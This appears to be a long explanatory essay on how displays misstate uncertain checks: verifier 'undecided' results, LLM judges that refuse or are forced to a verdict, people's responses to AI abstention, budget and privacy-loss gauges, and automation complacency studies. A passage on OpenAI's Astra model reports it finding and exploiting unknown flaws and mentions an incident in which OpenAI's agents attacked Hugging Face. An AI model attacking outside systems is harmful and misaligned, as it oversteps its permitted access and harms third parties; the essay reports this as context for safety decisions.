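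Solvers, the programs that do much of this checking, return "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". These words can mislead operators when they appear on a display. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that solvers in this annual competition for neural-network verifiers receive a description of a violation. "Satisfiable" therefore means a violation exists, and "unsatisfiable" means the property holds. "Violated", "proved" and "undecided" are safer labels.

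A very small network shows how a verifier can fail to decide. It takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A fast verifier checks each unit separately and finds that *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, since *y* could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once. Searching for a counterexample doesn't help either, because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1.

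The verifier can settle the question by splitting the inputs. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0, and if *x* is negative, *a* is 0. In both cases *y* is at most 1. The best tools in the competition combine bounds with splits in this way, but each split can double the number of pieces, so checking a large network can exceed any time limit. If the requirement were that *y* never exceeds 0.8, the first bound would still be 2, but trying *x* = 1 would reveal a violation. The loose bound alone therefore does not show whether the requirement holds.

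"Verified" also applies only to the property someone wrote down. A common one is local robustness, which means a network gives a particular picture the same label after any small change to its pixels. In one set of competition problems, "small" means at most 2 steps on a colour scale of 0 to 255. A proof covers every such change, which testing could not, but it doesn't cover the next picture or a rotated copy of the same one. A proof that an invoice model never pays more than $500 doesn't show that it pays the right supplier, so "Proved: no payment above $500" is a better label than "Verified".

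Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's conditions by a tiny margin, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer discredits a proof, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how a particular program rounds.

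### 70 proved, 5 refuted, 25 undecided

Suppose a verifier checks an invoice model on 100 cases. It proves the requirement for 70, finds a violation in 5 and leaves 25 undecided. All the statements in the table are true.

| Statement on the display | Calculation | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| "5% failures" | 5 of 100 | Another 25 cases could also fail. |
| "95% without a violation" | 95 of 100 | Only 70 of those 95 have a proof. |
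| "70% proved" | 70 of 100 | The undecided cases could all be fine. |
| "93% of decided cases passed" | 70 of 75 | A quarter of the cases are not in the figure. |

The share of the 100 cases that meet the requirement lies between 70%, if every undecided case is a violation, and 95%, if none is. This range is certain if the verifier is sound, unlike the confidence bounds for a run of trials without a failure. A better verifier or more time could narrow it, but running more cases wouldn't. The range doesn't apply to cases outside the 100.

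Now suppose a second model has 80 cases proved, 12 refuted and 8 undecided, so its share lies between 80% and 88%. It has more proofs than the first model but also more refutations. The two ranges overlap, so it is still unknown which model is safer. A company that requires 90% can reject the second model but can't yet accept or reject the first. An operator can work this out from counts such as "70 proved, 5 refuted, 25 undecided", but not from any single percentage in the table.

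### Undecided cases in the 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of roughly 3,370 cases in the main track, which leaves about 6% without a correct answer. Almost a third of the cases came from one problem set that the winner solved completely. Without that set, the share without a correct answer rises to about 9%.

The share of cases left undecided varied greatly between problem sets. The winner solved all 186 cases in a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but left 20% undecided in a set of image classifiers called cifar100, where no other tool did better. In a set called vit, it left 77 of 200 cases undecided, while ACT, which finished tenth overall, proved all 200. No other tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's proofs. If those proofs are correct, the 77 undecided verdicts reflected a weakness in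 the winning tool, not a danger in the networks.

In another set, 37% of the problems were undecided, largely by design. Its creators first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them, or 5%, timed out. They then built a set of 60 problems, taking 30% of them from those timeouts. The 5% is the better guide to how often a verifier fails on such networks. The timeouts alone used almost 35 days of computing.

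The scoring rules discourage guessing. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero. If a guess is right with probability *p*, its expected score is 10*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 94%. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 cases in the largest set, but 86 penalties reduced its score to −3,270, which counted as zero. In the same set, PyRAT left 33 cases undecided, made no mistakes and scored 10,470.

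The penalties cover missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, and even the winner received a penalty. A "proved" verdict is therefore only as reliable as the software that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, so a display should link to the counterexample. A claimed proof is much harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to produce proofs that other programs can verify.

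### When the checker is a language model

Companies also use language models as checkers, for example to judge whether another model's answers are correct. Such a judge can refuse to answer, reply in a format that the surrounding program can't read, state that it doesn't have enough information, or return a verdict with too little confidence to use. In the last case, the share of answers left undecided depends on a confidence threshold that somebody has to choose.

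Suppose a judge reads 200 answers from each of two new models, G and H. It passes 120 of G's answers, fails 40 and gives no verdict on 40. For H, the numbers are 130, 60 and 10.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% passed | 68% passed |
| Count them as passes | 80% passed | 70% passed |
| Count them as failures | 60% passed | 65% passed |

G wins under the first two rules and H under the third. Dropping missing verdicts, like skipping nulls in an average, is fair only if the missing cases resemble the rest. A judge may refuse to assess an answer because it contains something dangerous, so dropping refusals can remove the worst answers from the score. Counting missing verdicts as failures avoids this problem, but it also lowers the model's score for faults in the judge or in the program that reads the judge's replies.

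*JudgeSense* (2026), a test of whether judges give the same verdict when somebody rephrases the question, records each call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and never assigns malformed output the nearest label. It leaves refusals out of the main consistency score, because otherwise a judge that refused everything would score a perfect 1.0. To keep refusals visible, it reports how often the judge refused and how many pairs each score is based on. Where judges refused, it also compares them on the items that all of them answered, and gives a second figure that counts every refusal as disagreement. If both figures rank the judges the same way, the treatment of refusals doesn't matter much.

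A program can also avoid missing verdicts by forcing one. When a model is judging between answers A and B, the program can check which letter is more likely to be the first word of the model's reply, without letting it write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* on 924 pairs where the model did not begin its reply by choosing a letter. When they swapped the order of the answers, the forced verdict switched to the other answer in 89.7% of pairs, so it mostly reflected which answer came first. When they let the model write its reply, the rate was 47.5%, about the same as a coin toss. Many of these pairs were probably too close for the model to decide between, and forcing a choice made that indecision look like a preference.

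Forced verdicts are hard to spot from a judge's accuracy, which changed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge opens its reply with a verdict, a measure that needs no human labels.

Even a "not enough information" verdict depends partly on how the question is worded. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied the wording while giving models the same neutral evidence. A confident statement attributed to the assistant earlier in the conversation lowered the abstention rate of Google's Gemma by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on a claim, the abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points, although part of this rise may come from the scoring, which counted a failure to confirm the claim as an abstention. A dashboard that tracks "not enough information" verdicts from month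 to month should therefore also record when anyone changes the checker's instructions.

### How people respond when an AI abstains

An undecided case often goes to a person, and what the display tells that person can affect their answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, leaving them to a human because it was unsure. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

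Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when the message said only that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On photographs that the AI had got wrong, accuracy was 41.9% when the prediction appeared alone and averaged 50.6% with the other messages (guessing would give 50%).

Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message may have led people to concentrate harder, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that photographs without the message seemed easy, much as untagged headlines can seem checked, because nobody told participants that the AI had deferred on every photograph.

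The harm from showing predictions also depends on how often they are wrong. Compared with participants who saw no message, those who saw only a prediction did 8.7 points worse when it was wrong and 5.1 points better when it was right. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred on. At that rate, the same gains and losses would nearly cancel out, leaving participants about 0.7 points worse off overall. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would apply to other tasks or to experts. The case for hiding an uncertain prediction is therefore weaker than the case for saying that the AI deferred.

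A person who takes over an undecided case should also be free to leave it undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer difficult questions. Access to AI advice, which was wrong by design, almost eliminated their willingness to decline, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes restored only part of that willingness. If a screen shows the AI's guess beside a case the AI could not decide, the human reviewer may give a confident verdict for the same reason.

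Abstaining can also change how people treat the advice they receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions to make with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser showed "No advice available." on two of the decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. On those, participants who rated themselves as expert switched to the recommended option 53.3% of the time if they had seen the adviser abstain and 38.2% if they had not. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

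The researchers told participants that the adviser would give input when that input was judged useful, but they chose the abstentions at random. The abstentions therefore did not indicate how good the advice was, yet the self-rated experts still became more receptive to it. This did no harm because the advice was always sound, but the same response to a worse adviser would be overtrust. Part of the difference may also come from the comparison group, which received a recommendation for an alternative option where the other group saw an abstention, even if their first choice was already good.

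Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found no such gain in trust. Their 599 participants rated an AI's responses to 18 general questions. The AI refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and about half of the answers it gave were false. Participants did not rate those answers as more accurate when the AI sometimes refused. They recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

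When there were two refusals, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, the increase was small and not statistically significant. The two studies are compatible because Wolczynski and colleagues measured what people did with advice, while Nahar and colleagues measured how people rated answers. Only Wolczynski and colleagues presented abstaining as a deliberate policy. Nahar and colleagues' participants lost nothing by receiving a false answer, so their ratings are poor evidence of what an operator needs. The ratings do show why a vendor that tunes its product for satisfaction will be tempted to remove the "undecided" verdict.

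### "Cannot rule out" and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI handled a model more strictly because of an inconclusive finding. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

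The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent. It would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

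On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. More testing then settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but a perfect score could not show the limit of its ability, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen the problems in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it turn new flaws in a protected browser into a working attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

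This caution led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, though some of its pauses that summer followed a separate incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI also warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The outcome supports OpenAI's decision, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often an undecided result will turn out to be dangerous. The phrase "cannot rule out" could also mislead on a dashboard, because it is true of any untested model, and OpenAI used it because Astra had performed strongly. An operator could distinguish the two situations if the display read "Critical level possible; early tests strong; further tests under way".

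### Should undecided count as failure?

The strongest reason to treat an undecided case as a failure is that it gives vendors an incentive to build systems that a verifier can handle. If undecided cases pass, a vendor can pass a check by building a system too large or too complicated for the verifier.

The objection is that the rule blocks users' work when a checker is too slow or weak to decide. A company that blocked every undecided case in the vit set would have blocked 77 of 200 using the competition's overall winner, and none using ACT. The company might instead check an easier property, such as robustness to smaller changes, which would produce more green cells without making anything safer. Or somebody might switch the check off, as with other rules that stop work too often.

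Whether to block a case depends on the costs. If an undecided case is a violation with probability *q*, a violation causes a loss *L*, and blocking a harmless case costs *c*, then blocking is cheaper on average when

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

For a loss of $2,000 and a delay costing $20, the threshold is about 1%. In the example with 100 cases, 5 of the 75 decided ones were violations, or 6.7%, so blocking the undecided cases would make sense if they had a similar violation rate. If a delay cost $200, the threshold would be 9%, and the company would do better to let the payments through. The estimate of *q* is uncertain because undecided cases are the hard ones, and their violation rate may be higher or lower than that of the decided cases. Sending them to a second tool or a person is often better than blocking or allowing them all.

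An organisation can block an undecided case without displaying it as a failure. An engineer who reads "failed" will look for a fault that may not exist, and one who reads "passed" will stop looking. The display can show both that the case is blocked and that the checker could not decide it.

| Why there is no verdict | What the display could say | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier ran out of time. | "Payment held: undecided after 60 seconds" | Allow more time or try another tool. |
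| The bound was too loose. | "Payment held: loss proved to be at most $2,900; limit $2,000" | Try a tighter method. |
| The judge refused. | "Answer held: judge declined to assess it" | Have a person read the answer. |
| The program could not read the judge's reply. | "Answer held: judge's reply unreadable" | Repeat the call and repair the program if it happens again. |
| The judge lacked information. | "Answer held: judge had no purchase order to compare" | Supply the document. |

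## Why are indicators of a remaining budget misread?

A budget indicator often shows how much of an allowance is left. A program calculates this by subtracting recorded use from a limit, so any unrecorded use makes the remainder look larger than it is.

### Five jobs missing from the log

Suppose the invoice company lets its AI models spend $100 a day on computing. By noon, the log shows $40 of spending, but five jobs have not reported their costs. The screen shows a bar labeled "$60 left".

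If each of the five jobs can cost at most $10, together they have cost between $0 and $50. Total spending is therefore between $40 and $90, which leaves between $10 and $60. If there is no limit on what a job can cost, the operator knows only that at most $60 is left, and the company may already have spent more than its $100.

The bar is right only if all five jobs cost nothing, so it presents the best possible case as a fact. An operator who wants to start another job needs to know the worst case. With the $10 caps, the operator can be sure of affording one more job of the same kind, but without them can't be sure of affording any.

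An estimate of the missing costs might also help. If the finished jobs cost $4 each on average, the five jobs with no reported cost would add $20 and leave $40. But those jobs may still be running, and long jobs tend to cost more, so $40 is probably too high.

The program could instead reserve money, as a hotel does with a hold on a guest's card. It would deduct $10 when each job starts and return whatever the job did not use. The screen would show "$10 left", which is safe but can delay work unnecessarily. If the five jobs cost $4 each, $40 was actually available. Showing "$10 to $60 left; 5 jobs not reported" avoids both errors and lets the operator see what information would narrow the range.

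### Limits that nobody has set

A percentage bar also needs a limit to divide by. If a program stores a missing limit as infinity, the bar shows 0% whether spending is $40 or $40,000. It looks empty, as it would for an unused account, and an alert set for 80% can never go off. If the program stores the limit as null and then converts it to 0, the account appears overspent from the first dollar, an error that operators would at least notice.

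An infinity sign on a budget should mean that somebody decided against a cap, but an empty bar can have two other causes.

| Situation | What the display could say | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has chosen a limit. | "$40 used; no limit chosen" | Have somebody choose one. |
| Somebody decided not to have a limit. | "$40 used; unlimited until 30 June, approved by finance" | Watch how fast spending grows, and review the decision in June. |
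| A limit exists, but the dashboard does not have it, for example because a cloud provider sets it. | "$40 used; provider's limit unavailable" | Ask the provider, and expect that jobs could stop without warning. |

None of these cases justifies showing a percentage or a remainder. The amount used is still worth showing, preferably with its rate of growth, because even an unlimited budget is paid from an account that can run out of money.

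### Adding up privacy losses

Data privacy has a type of budget with an exact definition, which makes the effect of a gap easy to calculate. Some organisations, including the US Census Bureau, add random noise to the statistics they publish so that readers can learn little about any one person. Under differential privacy, the mathematical standard for this method, a number called epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can affect what the organisation publishes. For any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set of results *S*,

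*P*(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(result from *D*′ is in *S*)

If ε is 0, a person's entry has no effect on how likely each result is, so the results reveal nothing about that entry. If ε is 0.5, one entry can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely as another entry would. A larger ε permits a larger privacy loss. Many systems add a second parameter, δ, which allows a small probability that this guarantee fails. *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what experts want on a privacy label, calls the parameter assigned to a data release its "privacy budget".

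Losses from separate releases add up. If two releases use independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. With an epsilon of 0.5 each, one person's entry can change that product by a factor of at most e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1.0, so the total epsilon is 1.0. This rule is called basic composition. More advanced methods can prove a smaller total for many releases, usually by accepting a small delta.

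Suppose the organisation also publishes an exact count, without noise. If one person's answer changes that count from 12 to 13, then 13 is certain with one database and impossible with the other. No finite epsilon satisfies the definition, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + ∞ = ∞. The overall guarantee is permanently lost, because a published count can't be taken back. A dashboard that skips the third release still shows a total of 1.0. If the limit is 2.0, it also shows "1.0 left", and a manager may approve another release.

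The infinite total means that differential privacy no longer limits what a well-informed reader could learn. It does not prove that anyone's answer has leaked, and a reader who knows nothing about the other people in the database may learn very little from the count. If the third release contained noise but nobody recorded its epsilon, the right label would be "at least 1.0 used", and somebody might still find the missing figure in the program that made the release.

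A finite total can also be too large to be informative. The Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 across the many queries behind its 2020 redistricting data. Taken literally, that allows one person's data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of e^19.61, or about 330 million. The actual privacy loss may be far smaller, but a bound this loose guarantees very little. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, point out that epsilon generally has no upper limit and that there is no common agreement on how small is small enough. The meaning of a privacy bar that reads "50% used" therefore depends on the limit someone chose for it.

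### How people understand epsilon

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested, on 963 people in the US, ways of explaining epsilon. Participants imagined that their company was asking whether they felt supported by their manager, and that they wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation. In this scenario, the manager knew that everyone else would answer "yes" and would receive only the number of "no" answers, with noise added.

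The true number is 0 or 1, so the manager's best guess is that the employee said "no" whenever the reported number is above 0.5. With the researchers' noise, a true 0 comes out above 0.5 with probability ½e^(−ε/2). The table gives the results per 100 possible reports. The rows for 1 and infinity follow from the same formula and were not part of the experiment.

| Epsilon | Manager suspects a "no" if the employee did not give one | Manager suspects a "no" if the employee gave one |
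|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |
| ∞ (no noise) | 0 | 100 |

One group of participants read these odds in a sentence, and a second group read the sentence and also saw an array of 100 icons. A third group saw five sample reports for each choice, with numbers that could be negative or fractional. Everyone then answered two true-or-false questions about the risk. Compared with the group that saw sample reports, the sentence group answered 0.57 more questions correctly on average, and the icon group answered 0.71 more.

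People who saw the sample reports had the worst understanding but were the most willing to share their answers. Their odds of sharing were about one and a half times those of people who read the sentence, and about twice those of people who saw the icons. This looks like false reassurance, although some participants said they would answer honestly whatever the risk. Participants in general became less willing to share as epsilon rose, when somebody explained it to them.

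People could not reliably judge how well they understood the protection. None of the three explanations made them significantly more confident in their understanding than a general description without epsilon did.

Many people never see a number. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) condensed more than 70 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers into six typical ones. In two surveys, they asked a total of 2,424 people about sharing salary details or medical records. Each description raised people's expectations of protection against different kinds of leak, and some of those expectations would be wrong for some systems. For example, one common form of differential privacy protects the published statistics but leaves the original data on a central server, where a hacker could steal them.

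The descriptions did not make people more willing to share overall. Cummings and colleagues suspect that the descriptions often addressed leaks that readers were not worried about. A budget bar has the same weakness, since readers cannot tell from "1.0 of 2.0 used" who might learn what. Neither study showed people a running total, so it is unknown how many would notice if the total left out a release.

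### Blank fuel gauges on Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way to Edmonton. It had taken off from Montreal and again from Ottawa with all three fuel gauges blank. The captain, Robert Pearson, glided it to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

The gauges had worked on the flight into Montreal. The processor that drove them had two channels, one of them faulty, and a technician in Edmonton had restored the readings by switching off the faulty channel. In Montreal, another technician switched it on again for a test, which blanked the gauges. The fuel truck's arrival distracted him, and he forgot to switch the channel off. Pearson had meanwhile misunderstood a conversation with the previous captain and expected to find the gauges blank, so he took the new fault for an old one that others had already accepted.

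Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, calls the take-off with blank gauges "a significant cause" of the accident. The airline's equipment list required at least two of the three to work. A message such as "blank since arrival in Montreal" would have contradicted Pearson's belief, but it might not have stopped him. He had read the list and knew it did not allow the flight, but he thought the maintenance department had authority to make an exception and had done so.

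Without gauges, the crew and technicians measured the fuel with sticks in the tanks and calculated how much to add. The truck's deliveries were measured in litres and the new aircraft's fuel plan was in kilograms, but the crew and technicians used a factor of 1.77, which converts litres to pounds. Lockwood reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows.

| Step | Calculation in Montreal | Correct calculation |
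|---|---|---|
| Fuel on board | 7,682 litres × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" | 7,682 litres × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Fuel to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 "kg" | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Litres to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 4,900 | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 ≈ 20,000 |

Overestimating the fuel on board almost halved the calculated amount to add. Converting that amount back to litres with the same wrong factor more than halved it again. The truck delivered 5,000 litres, a quarter of the amount needed.

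The crew asked for another measurement in Ottawa, but it didn't catch the error because the people there used practically the same conversion factor. The result matched what the crew expected, so nobody questioned it. A second measurement can reveal a misread stick, but it can only reveal a wrong conversion factor if it uses a different one.

Lockwood considers a mix-up of units too simple an explanation, because the accident had several causes, including poor communication throughout the airline. He also notes that nobody would have needed the calculation if the gauges had been working. The blank gauges at least gave no false reading, whereas the figure that people calculated to replace them was wrong.

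### Range left in an electric car

Drivers of electric cars care less about the energy left in the battery than about how far it will take them. The range display divides the remaining energy by the expected use per mile, so the range is uncertain even when the battery gauge is perfect. With 20 kilowatt-hours left, a car that uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours per mile can go 80 miles. Cold weather and high speed might raise its use to 0.4, which would cut the range to 50 miles.

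In *Displayed Uncertainty Improves Driving Experience and Behavior* (2015), Jung and colleagues had 73 people drive an electric car for 19 miles and found that a deliberately ambiguous range display preserved drivers' trust in the car. This offers some reassurance to designers who fear that showing uncertainty will put users off. But a driver can trust a car and still misjudge whether it will reach the next charger, so the result is limited evidence about whether people read the range correctly.

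Experience changes how people react to a low figure. *Understanding electric car 'range anxiety' could be key to wider acceptance* (2015) describes a study in which experienced drivers were less anxious than new ones when the range shown was shorter than the trip. Their lower anxiety could mean that they had learned how to stretch a charge, or just that they had got used to the warning.

### Budgets for AI agents

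The same division applies to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. Their developers mostly charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. An operator with $60 left wants to know how many more tasks that will pay for.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 programming tasks, four times each. On average, a model's most expensive run of a task cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A budget of $60 pays for 6 to 12 tasks if a typical task costs $5 to $10.

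People are poor at guessing which tasks will be expensive. Of the tasks that experts thought a programmer could finish in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. AI agents were not much better at forecasting their own token use. When Bai and colleagues tested them, the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. An indicator that deducted these forecasts from the budget when jobs started would still show too much money left. For two of the models, making the forecast also cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

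Other methods may do better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial can predict the token cost of a new programming task. A hard cap on each job needs no forecast, and it adds a lower bound to "at most $60 left". But a job stopped at its cap has used money and may have produced nothing. This might be rare with a generous cap, since Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs of a task were hardly more successful than the cheaper ones, though they did not test cutting runs short.

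Both papers measure what agents spend, not how people read the displays that track it. Experiments on how operators understand a spending, token or risk budget for AI agents are hard to find and may not exist.

A risk budget is probably the hardest to read. Suppose a company allows an agent a total failure probability of 2% a day. The agent takes ten actions, and a verifier proves that each of the first nine fails with probability at most 0.1%, but nobody checks the tenth. The probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so the first nine use at most 0.9%. The only proven bound for the tenth is 100%, so the bound for the day is also 100%. A dashboard that adds up only the checked actions shows "0.9% used, 1.1% left". An invoice eventually exposes an expense missing from a financial budget, but the unchecked action will usually turn out fine,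 so nobody will have a reason to correct the display.

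## What is automation complacency, and how good is the evidence for it?

An operator whose panel stays green for months will probably look at it less often. This is automation complacency only if the operator now monitors the system less than its reliability warrants. Applying that definition requires knowing how much monitoring would be enough, and much of the dispute over the concept is about whether anyone can work that out.

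### Trust, reliance, complacency and automation bias

Suppose a clerk at the invoice company uses a program that checks payments. Four terms describe different things about the clerk, and researchers measure each one differently.

| Term | What it means here | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The clerk expects the program to catch mistakes. | Ask the clerk. |
| Reliance | The clerk approves payments because the program passed them. | Count the payments approved without opening the invoice. |
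| Complacency | The clerk opens fewer invoices than the program's record justifies. | Compare how often the clerk looks with how often it would be worth looking. |
| Automation bias | The clerk goes by the program's verdict in place of the invoice. | Give a wrong verdict and see whether the clerk follows it. |

Trust and reliance are not mistakes in themselves. If the program is good, the clerk should rely on it.

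People also don't always rely on what they say they trust, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor test for complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. In one of them, by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when it came from an AI but followed it anyway. In another, by Sato and colleagues, people worked with a warning system that was only 70% reliable. Those in a high-risk condition trusted it more, yet still monitored it effectively.

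Complacency and automation bias are harder to separate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it. The same review reports that automation bias affects both teams and individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

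A clerk who follows a wrong verdict may have skipped the invoice, read it and decided that the program was more likely to be right, or looked at the wrong amount without noticing it. Only the first is clearly a failure to monitor. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably, so their review does not separate these cases.

### The experiment with steady and varying automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported what it described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

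For some participants, the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the varying one. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine was steady.

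The second result rules out the simplest explanation, that people stop paying attention as soon as a machine takes over. Participants looked away when they had other tasks to do. Most operators of decision-support displays also have other tasks, so the first experiment is closer to their situation.

Some routines in the steady condition were consistently poor, so high reliability alone does not explain the result. The changes every ten minutes may have reminded people that the routine could fail. If so, a panel that looks the same every day would encourage complacency even when the system behind it is mediocre.

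The effect does not appear in every experiment. An earlier study used a simulated air traffic control task to test the prediction that people would be less alert and detect fewer conflicts between aircraft when a computer helped them look. The results did not support it.

### Missed events and wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. The participants were 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it outperformed those who had it.

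Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report (omission errors) and followed wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted (commission errors). The instruments were always right, so a student who checked them would have known what to do.

This means that a competent person working with an imperfect monitor may not catch every error that each would catch alone. An organisation that installs a checker and relies on the operator to catch whatever it misses may be relying on checks that the operator has stopped making. The experiment does not show that pilots are better off without an aid, because it deliberately included failures of the aid to study them, and an aid that rarely fails may prevent more mistakes than it causes.

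Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern among people who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas with a prompt. An image without a prompt may be healthy, or the software may have missed a tumour, and the display does not distinguish between the two. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's output, and 19 others examined them without it. The researchers chose the 30 cases that contained cancer so that the software was wrong on half of them.

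The readers with the software detected fewer of the cancers on average than the readers without it. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had not prompted correctly. All the readers had the images, so the software had not hidden any evidence.

However, the readers may have looked just as carefully. Where software prompts most cancers, a missing prompt is some evidence that an image is healthy. Readers who gave a missing prompt the weight it deserves in a clinic would have done badly on a test in which half the prompts for cancer were wrong. The two groups were also different people, tested in separate studies, so differences between the readers may explain some of the gap in results. Alberdi and colleagues concluded only that a possible automation bias deserved further study.

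Later experiments also suggest that users find it harder to notice when an AI has missed a target than when it has marked something harmless (Matzen et al., 2024, summarised by Romeo and Conti). Users can check a false alarm because the AI has marked it, but nothing shows them where to look for a missed target or for a risk that a dashboard never measured.

### Clinicians using AI

Healthcare is the most common setting in Romeo and Conti's review, with 11 of the 35 experiments. In one of these, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's rating, which was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' own ratings were correct.

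| Radiologists | AI's rating correct | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Less experienced radiologists more often accepted an AI rating that was too high. Omission errors were about equally common at every level, so experience seems to have protected these radiologists more against ratings that were too high than against ratings that were too low.

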